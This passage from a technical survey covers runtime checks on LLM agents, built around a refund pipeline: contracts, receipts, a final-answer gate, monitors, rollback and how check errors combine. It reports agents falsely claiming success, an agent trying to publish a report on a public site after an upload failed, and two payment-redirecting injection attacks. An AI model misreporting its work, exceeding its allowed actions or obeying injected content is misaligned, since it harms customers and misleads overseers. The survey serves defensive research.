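| MUST | Required steps and their dependencies | Lookup, approval, refund, email |
| BIND | Where each critical argument may come from | The amount comes from the order lookup |
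| VERIFY | What counts as success | The refund tool reports success for the same order and amount |

Ordinary code checks the contract for errors, such as circular dependencies or a critical argument without a permitted source. Each required step then becomes an obligation in a ledger, with a status. An obligation is PENDING until the steps it depends on are complete, ACTIVE when the agent may work on it, and VERIFIED when there is evidence that the agent has done it. It can be WAIVED only under an exemption already in the contract.

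When the agent proposes an action with outside effects, the system issues a single-use certificate for that exact tool and those exact arguments. After the tool returns, the system creates an effect receipt if four conditions hold:

1. The actual tool and arguments match the certificate.
2. The tool reports success.
3. The result meets the conditions under VERIFY.
4. The evidence for the arguments is still valid.

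Only a receipt can move such an obligation to VERIFIED. In the run with the failed refund, the ledger would develop like this:

| After | Lookup | Approval | Refund | Email |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | ACTIVE | PENDING | PENDING | PENDING |
| Order lookup | VERIFIED | ACTIVE | PENDING | PENDING |
| Approval | VERIFIED | VERIFIED | ACTIVE | PENDING |
| Error from the refund tool | VERIFIED | VERIFIED | ACTIVE | PENDING |

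The agent now says that it has refunded the money. The Final-Answer Gate accepts a claim of success only under this condition:

every hard obligation is VERIFIED or WAIVED

The refund and the email are neither, so the gate rejects the claim. It would also reject a claim of success from an agent that had done nothing. But the gate checks the ledger, not each sentence of the answer. If the refund were completed but the message gave a wrong delivery date, catching the error would still require a check such as C4, unless the contract included a requirement on the output.

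**What each stage contributes.** Liao and colleagues ran the agent on AgentDojo with one stage removed at a time. In the following table, completed tasks come from runs without an attack. A violation is a run that broke its task's structured requirements, and a false claim is a statement of success by the model that the task's state did not support.

| Version | Tasks completed | Successful attacks | Violations | False claims |
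|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full TraceGrant | 80.7% | 0% | 0% | 9.8% |
| No contract before the run | 79.0% | 0% | 64.2% | 42.7% |
| No checks during the run | 77.4% | 0.8% | 64.8% | 14.8% |
| No receipts | 68.4% | 0% | 0% | 16.3% |
| Plan in the prompt only | 84.0% | 3.3% | 42.4% | 31.7% |

The version that only gave the model a written plan completed the most tasks, but it broke the requirements in 42 percent of runs. The full system had no violations, but this is less impressive because the system enforces the kind of requirement that this column measures.

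With every stage in place, the model still falsely claimed success 9.8 percent of the time. The contract and the ledger made such claims rarer, but the gate still has to stop the rest. Removing the receipts reduced the number of completed tasks the most, probably because the ledger then counted failed actions as done, so the agent didn't retry them.

**The completion test.** Liao and colleagues tested the receipts and the gate directly on 126 cases built from 21 AgentDojo tasks. In 21 cases nothing went wrong, and in 18 the agent had to recover from a legitimate problem. In 63, an action had a fault: the tool failed, received different arguments from those authorized, or produced a result that did not meet the required conditions. In the other 24, the agent claimed success too early or after only part of the work.

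| Version | Faulty actions detected | False claims of success accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Full TraceGrant | 100% | 0% |
| No receipts | 0% | 58.2% |
| No Final-Answer Gate | 100% | 100% |

Without receipts, the gate still worked, but it relied on a ledger that marked an obligation as done as soon as the call was sent. The receipts detected every faulty action even when the gate was removed, but nothing in the pipeline then acted on those detections. A pipeline therefore needs both an accurate record of what happened and a rule that makes delivery of the final response depend on that record. The full system completed 79.3 percent of the cases in which nothing went wrong. Most of the shortfall may be due to the agent, since an undefended agent completed only 85.3 percent of ordinary AgentDojo tasks.

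Constructed faults are good evidence about which part of a system does what, because the researchers know where each fault is and can run the same case with and without a component. Such faults show much less about how well the system would do in real use. The researchers chose five kinds of fault that the receipts and the gate were built to catch, so 100 percent detection mainly confirms that the parts work as designed. It is also unsurprising that a system without a gate accepts every false claim. The mix of cases gives no estimate of how often real tools fail in these ways, a point Liu makes about a similar test.

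In a harder test, Liao and colleagues ran 100 attacks that relied on knowledge of the design, and two succeeded. In one, the user asked the agent to pay a bill in which the attacker had replaced the account number and the amount. The contract allowed the agent to take both from that file, so the agent paid the attacker 250, and the receipt correctly showed that the payment matched its certificate. In the other, a forged landlord's notice redirected a rent payment. The contract specified a source for the amount but not for the recipient, which was an optional argument of the tool.

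Both attacks produced valid receipts for payments to the wrong person. An acceptance rule can miss such attacks if its contracts are incomplete, and comparing them with expert-written contracts may not reveal what is missing. Two annotators had prepared reference contracts for all 97 AgentDojo tasks, and none of the generated contracts allowed more than its reference. Liao and colleagues conclude from the rent case that this comparison did not establish whether the reference contracts covered every optional argument that matters for security.

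The attacks provide little evidence about the final stage. Twenty of them targeted the receipts or the gate, but none produced a fault that those parts could detect, because earlier events had already determined the outcome. The evidence for the gate therefore comes mainly from the 126 constructed cases.

### Weighted scores

The strict rule treats a run with one violation like a run with ten. AgentLTL, the rule language of Elkoussy and Perez, instead gives each contract *i* a weight *wᵢ* and computes a compliance score:

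score = 1 − (total weight of the violated contracts) / (total weight of all contracts)

If C1 to C5 have equal weights, each of the three bad refund runs scores 0.8. A pipeline that delivers every response scoring at least 0.8 would deliver all three.

Higher weights for the important contracts help only up to a point. Let *W* be the total weight and *θ* the lowest score that the pipeline accepts. Violating contract *i* alone gives a score of 1 − *wᵢ*/*W*, so that contract can stop a response by itself only if:

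*wᵢ* > (1 − *θ*) *W*

With *θ* = 0.9, a contract needs more than a tenth of the total weight to have a veto, so at most nine contracts can have one. Adding contracts can take away the vetoes of existing ones. For example, five equal contracts each have a veto at this threshold, but if a developer adds five style contracts of the same weight, none of the ten does. The strict rule corresponds to *θ* = 1, where every contract has a veto and the weights no longer matter.

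Contracts that were never triggered also raise the score if they count as satisfied. The run with the failed refund scores 0.8 if C3 counts as satisfied and 0.75 if it is excluded. Under the strict rule, the result is the same either way.

Elkoussy and Perez introduced the weights because equal ones made the score brittle. One early arithmetic error changes the arguments of many later calls, each of which then fails its own check. They therefore gave checks of exact arguments a low weight and put about 73 percent of the total weight on the order and number of calls. These weights are sensible for judging whether a model follows a procedure, but for a refund, the exact amount is one of the things that matter most.

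A graded score is more useful in training because, under the strict rule, nearly every early attempt by a weak model would score zero, and a nearly correct run would score the same as a hopeless one. Elkoussy and Perez trained a model with four billion parameters, basing half of the reward on the compliance score and the rest on correct answers and similarity to a reference trace. On their benchmark of synthetic procedures, correct answers rose from 13.4 to 57.2 percent and the average compliance score from 0.56 to 0.78. Because the reward had several parts, these gains can't be attributed to the compliance score alone.

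The compliance score is a poor substitute for checking the answer. Without enforcement, Qwen3-Next-80B averaged 0.87 on compliance but answered only 43 percent of tasks correctly, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro averaged 0.74 and answered 94 percent correctly. Elkoussy and Perez warn against treating a high score as sufficient certification. The score is useful for training, comparing versions of an agent, and choosing which runs to review first.

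### Guarantees over many sessions

Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts*, starts from the observation that an agent based on a language model will sometimes break rules, and asks how often it does so and how quickly it recovers. Hard constraints, such as a spending limit, must hold at every step. Soft constraints, such as a professional tone, may fail briefly. An agent satisfies a contract with parameters (*p*, *δ*, *k*) if two conditions hold over sessions that start in a permitted state:

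- With probability at least *p*, every hard constraint holds at every step.
- With probability at least *p*, whenever the share of satisfied soft constraints falls below 1 − *δ*, it returns to at least 1 − *δ* within *k* steps.

With *δ* = 0.1 and *k* = 3, for example, up to a tenth of the soft constraints may fail at any time, and if more fail, the share must return to a tenth or less within three steps. Bhardwaj suggests a *p* of at least 0.99 for safety-critical uses and says 0.90 may be enough for agents that only give advice.

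Recovery matters because small failure rates add up. If an agent complies at each step with probability 0.99, independently of the other steps, it gets through 100 steps without a violation only 36.6 percent of the time. If a recovery mechanism repairs 95 percent of violations in time, the probability that no violation goes unrepaired is at least:

1 − 100 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.95

Bhardwaj describes this as turning exponential decay into linear decay, but the linear expression is a lower bound. Under the same assumptions, the exact probability is 0.9995¹⁰⁰, or about 0.951, and it still decays exponentially, though much more slowly. The improvement applies to soft constraints but not to a hard one such as C2, because no later step can repair a violation.

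This kind of guarantee describes an agent's behavior across sessions, so a company cannot use it to decide whether to deliver a particular response. An agent with *p* = 0.99 may still break a hard constraint in one session out of a hundred. A company would also need 299 independent sessions in a row without a hard violation to be 95 percent confident that *p* is at least 0.99.

In Bhardwaj's 1,980 experimental sessions with seven models, compliance with hard constraints ranged from 88 to 100 percent. The lower figure is below even the 0.90 suggested for advisory agents. A company could use such results to decide whether an agent is ready for release, or how much human review it needs, and still apply the strict rule to every refund the agent reports.

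## What happens after a check fails

Under the strict rule, a failed check keeps the final response from the customer, but someone still has to deal with the damaged order. The pipeline's options depend mainly on when the check failed. If the monitor rejects a refund call before the tool runs, no money has moved and the agent can try another way. If C2 fails at the end of the run, the refund has already gone out without approval, and the pipeline can only limit the harm.

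The possible responses, from mildest to most severe, are:

| Response | What the agent sees | State of the outside world |
|---|---|---|
| Log | Nothing | The action takes effect |
| Warn | A warning, often after the action | The action takes effect |
| Block with an explanation | The broken rule and the reason | This action has no effect, and earlier ones stand |
| Ask for a missing step | The name of the step | Earlier actions stand, and a duty is open |
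| Repair the response | The claims that failed | Unchanged, if nobody has received the text |
| Rerun an earlier step | The reason and a new attempt | Earlier actions stand, and the rerun may repeat them |
| Escalate to a person | A pause, then a decision | Unchanged by the agent, but deadlines keep running |
| Stop | Nothing more | Whatever the completed steps left behind |

### Logging, warning and blocking

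Logging suits soft contracts and new rules whose false-alarm rate is still unknown. The agent gets no feedback from the log, so it may break the same rule again at the next step.

In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a check that runs after a tool call can send a warning to the model, but it runs too late to block the call. That is good enough for a badly formatted file, which the agent can rewrite, but not for a payment. A check that runs before the call can block it, but only if its script exits with the right code. If the script exits with code 2, Claude Code blocks the call and sends the error text to the model. With other error codes, it shows the text only to the user and the call goes ahead.

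A block is more useful if the agent learns how to proceed. The monitor of Xiao and colleagues returns the name of the contract, a short explanation and, where possible, a replacement or the required next step. If an agent proposes a refund too early, for example, the message gives the policy check as the next step. In some healthcare tasks, the agent received such a message and could have retried but did not, leaving permitted work undone.

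An agent may also react to an obstacle by doing something worse. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an internal case in which an upload to a company drive failed and the agent then tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. A classifier blocked the attempt, which a rule covering only the original upload tool would have missed.

When the agent is about to finish with a duty still open, Xiao and colleagues' monitor lists the duty and asks the agent to perform it. This works well for C3, since a late confirmation email still satisfies the contract, but it cannot repair a violation of C2, which is permanent.

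### Repairing the response and rerunning steps

If the draft reports a refund of $83 instead of $38, the pipeline can return the draft to the agent with the wrong figure marked, or replace it with text from a template. This is the simplest repair because only the text changes, but it may leave the underlying problem unsolved. When C5 fails because the refund tool returned an error, the agent can make the response true by writing that the refund failed, but the customer still has no money. The pipeline must also run all the end-of-run checks on the new draft, since a rewrite can introduce new errors. Each further attempt raises the chance that an imperfect check will accept a bad response.

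Before allowing a retry, the pipeline must determine whether the work was bad or the check was broken. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) point out in *Bounded Loops* that the two can look identical. Suppose a check fails because it cannot read a file. If the agent wrote the file, it should get the error message and another attempt. If the file is the check's own reference data, which the agent is not allowed to change, retrying is pointless and the run should stop. Their system decides based on which files the developer allowed the agent to write. Before they adopted this rule, 24 of their own checkers reported empty or malformed work as a broken check, which ended the run when the agent should have had a chance to fix the problem.

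Sometimes a check fails because of a mistake in an earlier step. For example, a pipeline might look up an order, calculate the refund and draft a reply, without moving any money. If the draft fails because the refund amount is wrong, redrafting it will not help. The pipeline has to redo the calculation and then the draft. It also has to reset the attempt count for both steps, because either may have reached its limit.

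Refilling the attempts can keep a run from ever ending. Suppose each step has its own repair budget, which limits how often it can send work back, and every rerun refills the budgets of the steps it repeats. Two steps can then send work back to each other forever, because each step's budget is full again by its next turn. Repair budgets that were never refilled would eventually run out, but developers could easily treat the repair budget like the attempt budget and reset both.

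Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore use one repair budget for the whole run and never refill it. Let *mᵥ* be the number of attempts that step *v* may make in one round, and *R* the number of times the whole pipeline may send work back. The total number of attempts is then at most:

(*R* + 1) × (sum of *mᵥ* over all steps)

With two attempts for the lookup, three for the calculation, three for the draft and *R* = 2, the limit is 3 × (2 + 3 + 3) = 24 attempts. Without repairs it would be 8. The formula assumes that every step uses all its attempts in every round, so the real maximum may be lower. If both repairs go back to the calculation, the lookup doesn't run again and the maximum is 8 + 6 + 6 = 20. The limit of 24 is looser, but an operator can calculate it from the settings before the run starts.

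The proof tracks how many repairs are left and how many attempts are left in the current round. Each attempt reduces the attempts left. A repair can add attempts, but it reduces the repairs left, which never increase, so the process must end. The proof also assumes that each attempt ends and that the run is not waiting for a person. The system counts past repairs from its permanent log because a counter in memory would reset to zero after a crash. When Bhardwaj and colleagues removed this safeguard, their test ran without ending.

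A step can also stop before it reaches its limit if its attempts no longer change anything. With a limit of ten attempts and a window of three, a step that makes no progress stops after three attempts. In scripted tests with four different amounts of early progress, the steps stopped exactly where the formula for this rule predicted.

The run can still fail. One of their loops reached its limit on every run because the agent process returned empty output, and no log entry recorded the cause. The limit also doesn't stop a step from repeating its side effects within the allowed attempts. If the calculation step in the example also paid the refund, three attempts in each of three rounds could produce nine payments. Such a step needs an idempotency key, an identifier that lets the payment service recognise a repeated request and carry it out only once.

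### Escalating to a person

A person can find out things that the monitor cannot, such as whether the goods arrived damaged. Claude Code's auto mode, which uses a classifier to review tool calls, goes back to asking the user for approval after three blocked calls in a row or twenty in a session. Repeated blocks are a sensible reason to escalate to a person, since they suggest that the agent is stuck or that the rule does not fit the task.

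People are not a dependable last check, though. Anthropic found that users approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts. It then paid 1,053 testers to work on coding tasks and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6 percent of these commands, while a classifier blocked 89 percent of them. The testers' refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

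The testers were not working on their own projects and may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also published the study to support making the classifier the default. Still, the drop over a session suggests that frequent requests tire reviewers. Users rejected 39 percent of the plans that Claude presented for approval, so they may pay more attention to a few larger decisions. For the refund pipeline, this is a reason to escalate rarely and to show the reviewer the broken contract and the relevant steps of the trace.

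### Stopping the run

Elkoussy and Perez measured what happens when a monitor stops an agent instead of letting it correct itself. They compared three settings with the same constraints:

- **No enforcement:** the agent finishes, and the program scores the trace afterwards.
- **Block-and-warn:** the monitor blocks a violating call and warns the agent. If the agent's very next call is identical, the monitor treats this as a deliberate decision and lets it through.
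- **Soft-block:** the monitor blocks the call and explains why, but ends the run after three violations of the same constraint.

Seven models each made 360 runs per setting, on synthetic procedures that needed between 2 and 50 calls to simple arithmetic tools. Their average compliance scores were:

| Model | Compliance, no enforcement | Compliance, block-and-warn | Compliance, soft-block |
|---|---|---|---|
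| Gemma-4-26B | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.623 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.877 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.799 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.530 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.937 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.739 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.724 |

Block-and-warn raised compliance for five of the seven models. The agent loses a turn when the monitor blocks a call, but it can still take the right step next. The warnings also kept some agents from finishing too early. Most of the improvement was in the order of calls. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, for example, passed 76 percent of the checks on the overall sequence, up from 12 percent. The two Qwen models became slightly less compliant, and Elkoussy and Perez have no general explanation of when enforcement helps or hurts.

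The paper describes soft-block as the worst setting for four models, but in its table soft-block has the lowest compliance for only three: Qwen3-Next, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.6. The paper explains that stopping a run prevents recovery. A stopped run also leaves its later steps undone, so one repeated mistake can lead to violations of other constraints. Without enforcement, DeepSeek-V4-Flash passed 65 percent of the checks on choosing the right branch, but it passed only 21 percent under soft-block, probably because many runs ended before they reached the branch.

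Soft-block, however, lowered the share of correct answers for all seven models. Block-and-warn raised it for Gemma-4-31B, from 51 to 91 percent, and for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, from 56 to 79 percent, but lowered it for the other five. DeepSeek-V4-Pro fell from 94 to 71 percent because it had often reached the right answer by a route that the constraints forbid.

The agents repeated a blocked call exactly in only about 2 percent of cases, but they may have broken the rules more often than that, because a changed call could break the same rule again. Gemma-4-26B caused roughly 96,000 of the 135,000 blocks, and its answers did not improve. Block-and-warn also lets a repeated call through, which makes it unsuitable for a hard contract such as C2, since an agent could issue an unapproved refund by making the same call twice.

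Stopping a run in this experiment could not cause damage outside it because the tools only did arithmetic. Elkoussy and Perez warn that stopping a real workflow partway through a transaction can leave the system in an inconsistent state and cause harm. If the refund run stops between the payment and the confirmation, the customer has the money but no notice, and an employee who finds the ticket still open might issue the refund again.

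A run that has to stop should leave a record of which effects have occurred and which duties remain unmet. Bhardwaj and colleagues set aside part of the run's budget so that an agent that reaches its limit can still write a handover note. The code that runs the tools is a better source for the list of effects than the agent's account.

### Undoing what has already happened

Withholding the final response does not undo actions the agent has already taken, such as sending money or an email. The pipeline can undo changes to files and databases it controls through rollback, which restores a saved earlier state. Other actions require compensation, a new action that counteracts the old one. For example, the pipeline could ask the payment service to reverse an unapproved refund. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) notes that nobody can unsend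 an email, so the pipeline can only send a correction.

In 1987, database researchers proposed a form of compensation called a saga, which divides a long task into small transactions and pairs each with an action that undoes it. If a transaction fails, the system undoes the completed ones in reverse order. According to *POLAR* (2026), a system called SagaLLM applies this to agents by preparing the undoing actions when it builds the workflow. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) objects that SagaLLM relies on a language model to find the right undoing action and its inputs, and the model can get both wrong. It is safer for developers to define the undoing action when they define the tool.

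Compensation can itself fail. It is a separate operation with its own permissions and dependencies, according to *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026). The paper also points out that an error message does not prove that the operation had no effect. If the refund tool times out after the payment service has moved the money, a retry could pay the customer twice. If the money never moved, compensation could charge the customer for a refund they never received. The pipeline therefore has to find out whether the money moved before it retries or compensates. An idempotency key helps only if the payment service stores it, and the pipeline's own records can't replace that.

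*Agentic Transaction* (2026) sets the goal that a failed run should leave no invalid side effects behind. Few systems come close to meeting it. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) classified 435 works, and only 27 of them offered any way to roll back. The goal cannot be met for an email that has already been sent.

### Holding effects back until the checks pass

The alternative is to delay the effects of the agent's actions until after the check. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) treats a whole task as one transaction. The agent changes a private copy of the files, and only it can read those changes. Messages and other external actions wait in an outbox. The system then checks the task as a whole, including how information passed from one step to the next. If the checks pass, it applies the file changes and releases the approved actions. Otherwise it discards both.

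In one example, an agent investigating an outage reads a log containing a secret key, summarises the log and prepares a message to colleagues. Each step is reasonable by itself, but the summary may carry the secret into the message. While the message is still in the outbox, the system can trace it back to the log before anyone receives it.

On 45 risky workflows, an unprotected agent carried out the harmful effect every time. Checks modelled on existing defences stopped 14 in advance, detected 5 too late and missed 26, while Cordon stopped all 45. Chen and colleagues designed the workflows around risks that show up only across several steps, and Cordon collects that kind of multi-step evidence. The result is good evidence for checking before release, but it does not show how often Cordon would miss a risk in ordinary use. When users approved every risky action, the average task took 31 seconds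 instead of 26, including the wait for approval.

In 15 trials with scripted failures, Cordon rolled back the private copy of the files in about 4 milliseconds, and the work could continue every time. Git's ordinary restore command left a median of 73 differences, and the work could not continue in any trial.

A refund fits this design less well than a file change, because a refund in the outbox has no result yet. C5 needs that result, so the pipeline has to check and release in stages. It checks the amount and the approval, releases the refund, confirms that it succeeded, and only then releases the email and the final response. If the refund fails, the pipeline can cancel the email, which is still in the outbox.

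Cordon cannot take back an action once it has left the outbox. If the system crashes at that moment, it resends the action only if it has evidence that the first attempt did not complete. Otherwise, it records the uncertainty for review or compensation. Cordon protects only actions that pass through it, so it cannot control a plugin's hidden side effects.

### Why streaming defeats the last check

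Chen and colleagues count the final output to the user as an external effect, like a payment or a message. Many chat applications release this effect too early by streaming the text, or showing it while the model is still writing. Suppose the refund tool has returned an error, but the response begins by saying that the agent has refunded $38.00. By the time the response is complete and C5 fails, the customer has read the claim. Deleting it from the screen is a form of compensation, but it comes too late if the customer has closed the window or another program has already acted on the text.

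A strict pipeline therefore has to hold the whole response until every end-of-run check has passed. The customer waits longer for the first word, but the application can meanwhile show progress messages, such as "order found", that ordinary code produces from the trace. The pipeline could also check and release one sentence at a time. That works for C4 and C5, which test individual figures and claims, but a completeness check needs the full text. In a longer conversation, the customer sees the agent's earlier replies before the run ends, so any refund claim in a reply needs the same check before that reply is sent.

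## How errors in the checks combine

A pipeline that releases a response only after all its checks pass depends on those checks being right. A check's false-reject rate β is the share of good responses it withholds, and its false-accept rate α is the share of bad responses it lets through. A developer has to know both, since a useless check that rejects everything still has α = 0.

Both rates can be high in practice. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) tested an end-of-run verifier on retail tasks. The verifier passed 54 of 137 runs with a wrong outcome (α = 39 percent) and rejected 16 of 92 with a correct one (β = 17 percent). Those 54 runs made up 42 percent of the 130 that passed, partly because the agent got most of the runs wrong. On a smaller set of airline tasks, α was the same, but the verifier rejected 7 of 17 correct runs.

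### Requiring every check to pass

A strict pipeline delivers a good response only if none of its checks wrongly rejects it. If *n* checks err independently and check *i* has false-reject rate βᵢ, the share of good runs that the pipeline withholds is:

β = 1 − (1 − β₁)(1 − β₂) … (1 − βₙ)

With 20 checks at 1 percent each, this is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18.2 percent.

Checks seldom err independently. Two checks that use the same parser, for example, will both reject a response that the parser can't read. Without any assumption about dependence, the combined rate lies within these limits:

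largest βᵢ ≤ β ≤ sum of all βᵢ

The combined rate is lowest when the checks all reject the same good runs, and highest when no two of them ever reject the same one. It can't exceed 100 percent, even if the sum does. For checks that each wrongly reject 1 percent of good runs:

| Number of checks | Good runs withheld, if independent | Possible range |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.9% | 1% to 5% |
| 20 | 18.2% | 1% to 20% |
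| 50 | 39.5% | 1% to 50% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 1% to 100% |

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) gives the corresponding limits on the chance that every component of a pipeline succeeds. Both limits are attainable, so only further information about the components can narrow the range. The lower limit is often too low to be useful. For example, it is zero for four components that each succeed 75 percent of the time.

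The upper limit can still be used to set the error rate allowed for each check. A company that wants to withhold at most 5 percent of good runs can allow each of 20 checks a false-reject rate of 0.25 percent, and the total stays within 5 percent however the errors overlap. To find the actual rate, the company can apply all the checks to runs it knows to be good and measure what share they would withhold. This is better than multiplying the separate rates because it needs no assumption about how the errors depend on each other.

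An average rate can also hide broken checks. For *VerifierBench* (2026), language models wrote programs to check the work of agents. Some of these programs rejected every test case for their task, good or bad, and they produced 88 to 96 percent of all false rejections, depending on the model that wrote them. In one batch, about a third of the 222 programs did this. Under the strict rule, a single such program would withhold every response it checks. But these programs are easy to find because they reject the first good run a developer tries.

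### Checks that guard against the same fault

Requiring every check to pass has the opposite effect on false accepts, because a bad run gets through only if all the checks miss it. Suppose two checks each miss 10 of 100 bad runs. If they miss different runs, nothing gets past both. If they miss the same runs, 10 percent gets through. If their errors are independent, the figure is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 percent. In general, with φ as the correlation between their misses, the share that gets past both is:

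0.01 + 0.09φ

A correlation of 0.5 gives 5.5 percent, more than five times the figure for independent checks.

Overlapping errors therefore reduce the number of good runs that 20 checks withhold, but they make a second check less useful as a backup.

The number of contracts is a poor measure of how much backup a pipeline has. C5, which compares claimed actions with tool results, doesn't check the order of steps, so it misses every refund made before approval. Only C2 covers this fault, so if it fails, none of the other four contracts will catch the error.

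*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* offers the most direct evidence on shared errors, although it measured agents at work and not checks. In 18,000 retail and finance tasks, one agent handed its work to another, and ordinary code scored both. The researchers kept the first agent the same and varied the model behind the second:

| Second agent | First agent fails | Second agent fails | Both fail | Both fail, among tasks where either fails |
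|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 39.4% | 37.2% | 36.3% | 90.0% |
| Smaller model, same vendor | 39.3% | 50.8% | 38.2% | 73.6% |
| Model from another vendor | 37.9% | 36.9% | 33.1% | 79.4% |

If two agents with the same model failed independently, both would fail on only 14.6 percent of tasks. Using a different model reduced the association between their failures, but choosing one from another vendor did not consistently reduce it further. The overlap in the last column is lowest for the smaller model mainly because that model often failed alone. The odds ratio, a measure of association that depends less on how often each agent fails, did not differ significantly between the two alternatives.

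The overlap could arise partly because the second agent receives the first one's faulty work. But the effect of sharing a model also appeared when agents worked separately on the same task, so the handoff can't be the whole explanation.

Studies of LLM judges find similar overlap. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that all nine judges on a panel were wrong on 5.1 percent of items, where independent errors would have produced less than one such item in the whole test. Their average error correlation ρ was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

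*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

For *k* = 9, the judges are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this number above 1/ρ, or about 2.6. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges had a lower correlation of 0.21 and were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. Differences in model family, prompt style and training seed did not eliminate the shared errors.

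No comparable figures exist for checks written as code, but the same problem could arise there. In *Bounded Loops*, Bhardwaj and colleagues describe a model that omits a case from its work and also writes a check that doesn't test for that case. They propose comparing how many faults get past checks written by the same model and by a different one, but they have not yet run the experiment.

### Repeated attempts

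A rejected agent usually gets another try, which gives the check another chance to make a mistake. If an agent submits up to *m* bad responses and each has an independent chance α of passing, the chance that one of them passes is:

1 − (1 − α)ᵐ

If a check passes a bad response with probability α = 5 percent, and its errors are independent, the chance that it passes at least one of five bad attempts is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 22.6 percent. For ten attempts, the chance is 40.1 percent. *Bounded Loops* points out that reported reliability figures usually leave out the number of attempts. Two companies could use the same agent and the same check, and report the same α, while one delivers far more bad responses because it allows more attempts.

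The attempts may not be independent, and this can lower or raise the risk. If the agent resubmits the same text to a deterministic check, the verdict can't change, so five attempts are no riskier than one. If the agent learns from each rejection how to satisfy the check without fixing the problem, α rises with each attempt. For example, if α is 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 percent over five attempts, regardless of earlier results, a bad response has a 56 percent chance of passing at least once. Bhardwaj and colleagues consider such a rise likely but lack the data to measure it.

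Most agents also produce some good responses, which end the run before a bad one is accepted. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) covers this case, assuming that attempts are independent and their number is unlimited. Let *s* be the chance that the check accepts an attempt and *b* the chance that an attempt is both wrong and accepted. The chance that the pipeline delivers a wrong response is *b*/*s*, and the average number of attempts is 1/*s*.

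Suppose the check accepts all good responses and 5 percent of bad ones. If the agent is wrong on 30 percent of attempts, *b* = 0.015 and *s* = 0.715, so 2.1 percent of delivered responses are wrong. If it is wrong on 90 percent, 31 percent of delivered responses are wrong, and the pipeline needs about seven attempts on average to deliver one. Retries are therefore reasonable for an agent that usually succeeds, but they make a weak agent look better than it is.

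*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes a way to combine several checks on one claim. Each passed check multiplies an evidence value by 1/*q*, where *q* is an upper limit on the chance that this check passes a false claim. The method accepts the claim only once the value reaches 1/δ, and rejects it if any check fails. The chance of accepting a false claim is at most δ, even if the model adapts. For δ = 1 percent and *q* = 0.2, three passed checks are enough, because 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 and 1/δ = 100.

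Choosing *q* is difficult because the value has to hold whatever happened in the earlier checks. Three judges with the same blind spot would not meet *q* = 0.2, since a false claim that got past the first would probably get past the others too. A rejected claim also must not be resubmitted, because each new review can add as much as another 1 percentage point to the chance that a false claim passes.

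### Adding a model judge to a code check

Some requirements, such as a fair explanation of a reduced refund, are hard to test in code, so a developer may want to add an LLM judge. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove a result about this that assumes nothing about the judge's quality. Let *D* be a deterministic check and *J* a judge, and let the pipeline accept a response only if both pass it. Then:

α(*D* and *J*) ≤ α(*D*)

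β(*D* and *J*) ≥ β(*D*)

Every bad response that passes both checks also passes *D*, so the judge can't add a false accept. Every good response that *D* rejects stays rejected, so the judge can't remove a false reject, though it may add some. If the pipeline accepted a response when either check passed it, both inequalities would reverse, and an attacker who deceived the judge could bypass the code. The software that accompanies *Bounded Loops* therefore doesn't allow this way of combining checks.

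When the checks are joined with "and", an attacker who manipulates the judge into passing a bad response still has to get it past the code check. The attacker could also make the judge reject good work, which would stop the pipeline but would not deliver anything false.

The theorem applies to a single submission, not to a run with retries. For example, a developer could add a judge to the pipeline whose agent is wrong on 30 percent of attempts. If the judge passes 90 percent of the bad responses that the code check missed but only half of the good ones, the false-accept rate per submission falls from 5 to 4.5 percent, consistent with the theorem. But the pipeline now rejects many good responses and tries again, so the share of delivered responses that are wrong rises from 2.1 to 3.7 percent. Such a judge is conceivable, since the judges that Advani tested favoured confident language over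 accurate reports. A developer who adds a judge should therefore measure the error rate of the delivered responses.

### Guarantees for a chain of steps

The same arithmetic applies to claims about a whole pipeline. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, propose three layers of protection for an agent such as a care robot. One checks the plan against the user's intent and the rules, another checks whether the current surroundings are ones the robot is certified for, and the last controls its movements. Each layer's guarantee is the assumption on which the next one relies. If the layers succeed with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃, the chance that all three succeed is at least:

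*p*₁ + *p*₂ + *p*₃ − 2

This holds under any dependence. With 95 percent for each layer, it guarantees 85 percent.

The paper also gives a tighter lower bound, which adds the probabilities that each pair of layers fails together, but the bound is wrong as printed. Suppose all three layers fail together on 5 percent of runs and all succeed on the rest. Each of the three pairs adds 5 points, which raises the bound from 85 to 100 percent, although all three layers succeed on only 95 percent of runs. Adding only two of the pairs, whichever two are chosen, gives a valid bound, which is exactly 95 percent here.

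An exact formula uses conditional probabilities:

P(all succeed) = P(1 succeeds) × P(2 succeeds, given 1) × P(3 succeeds, given 1 and 2)

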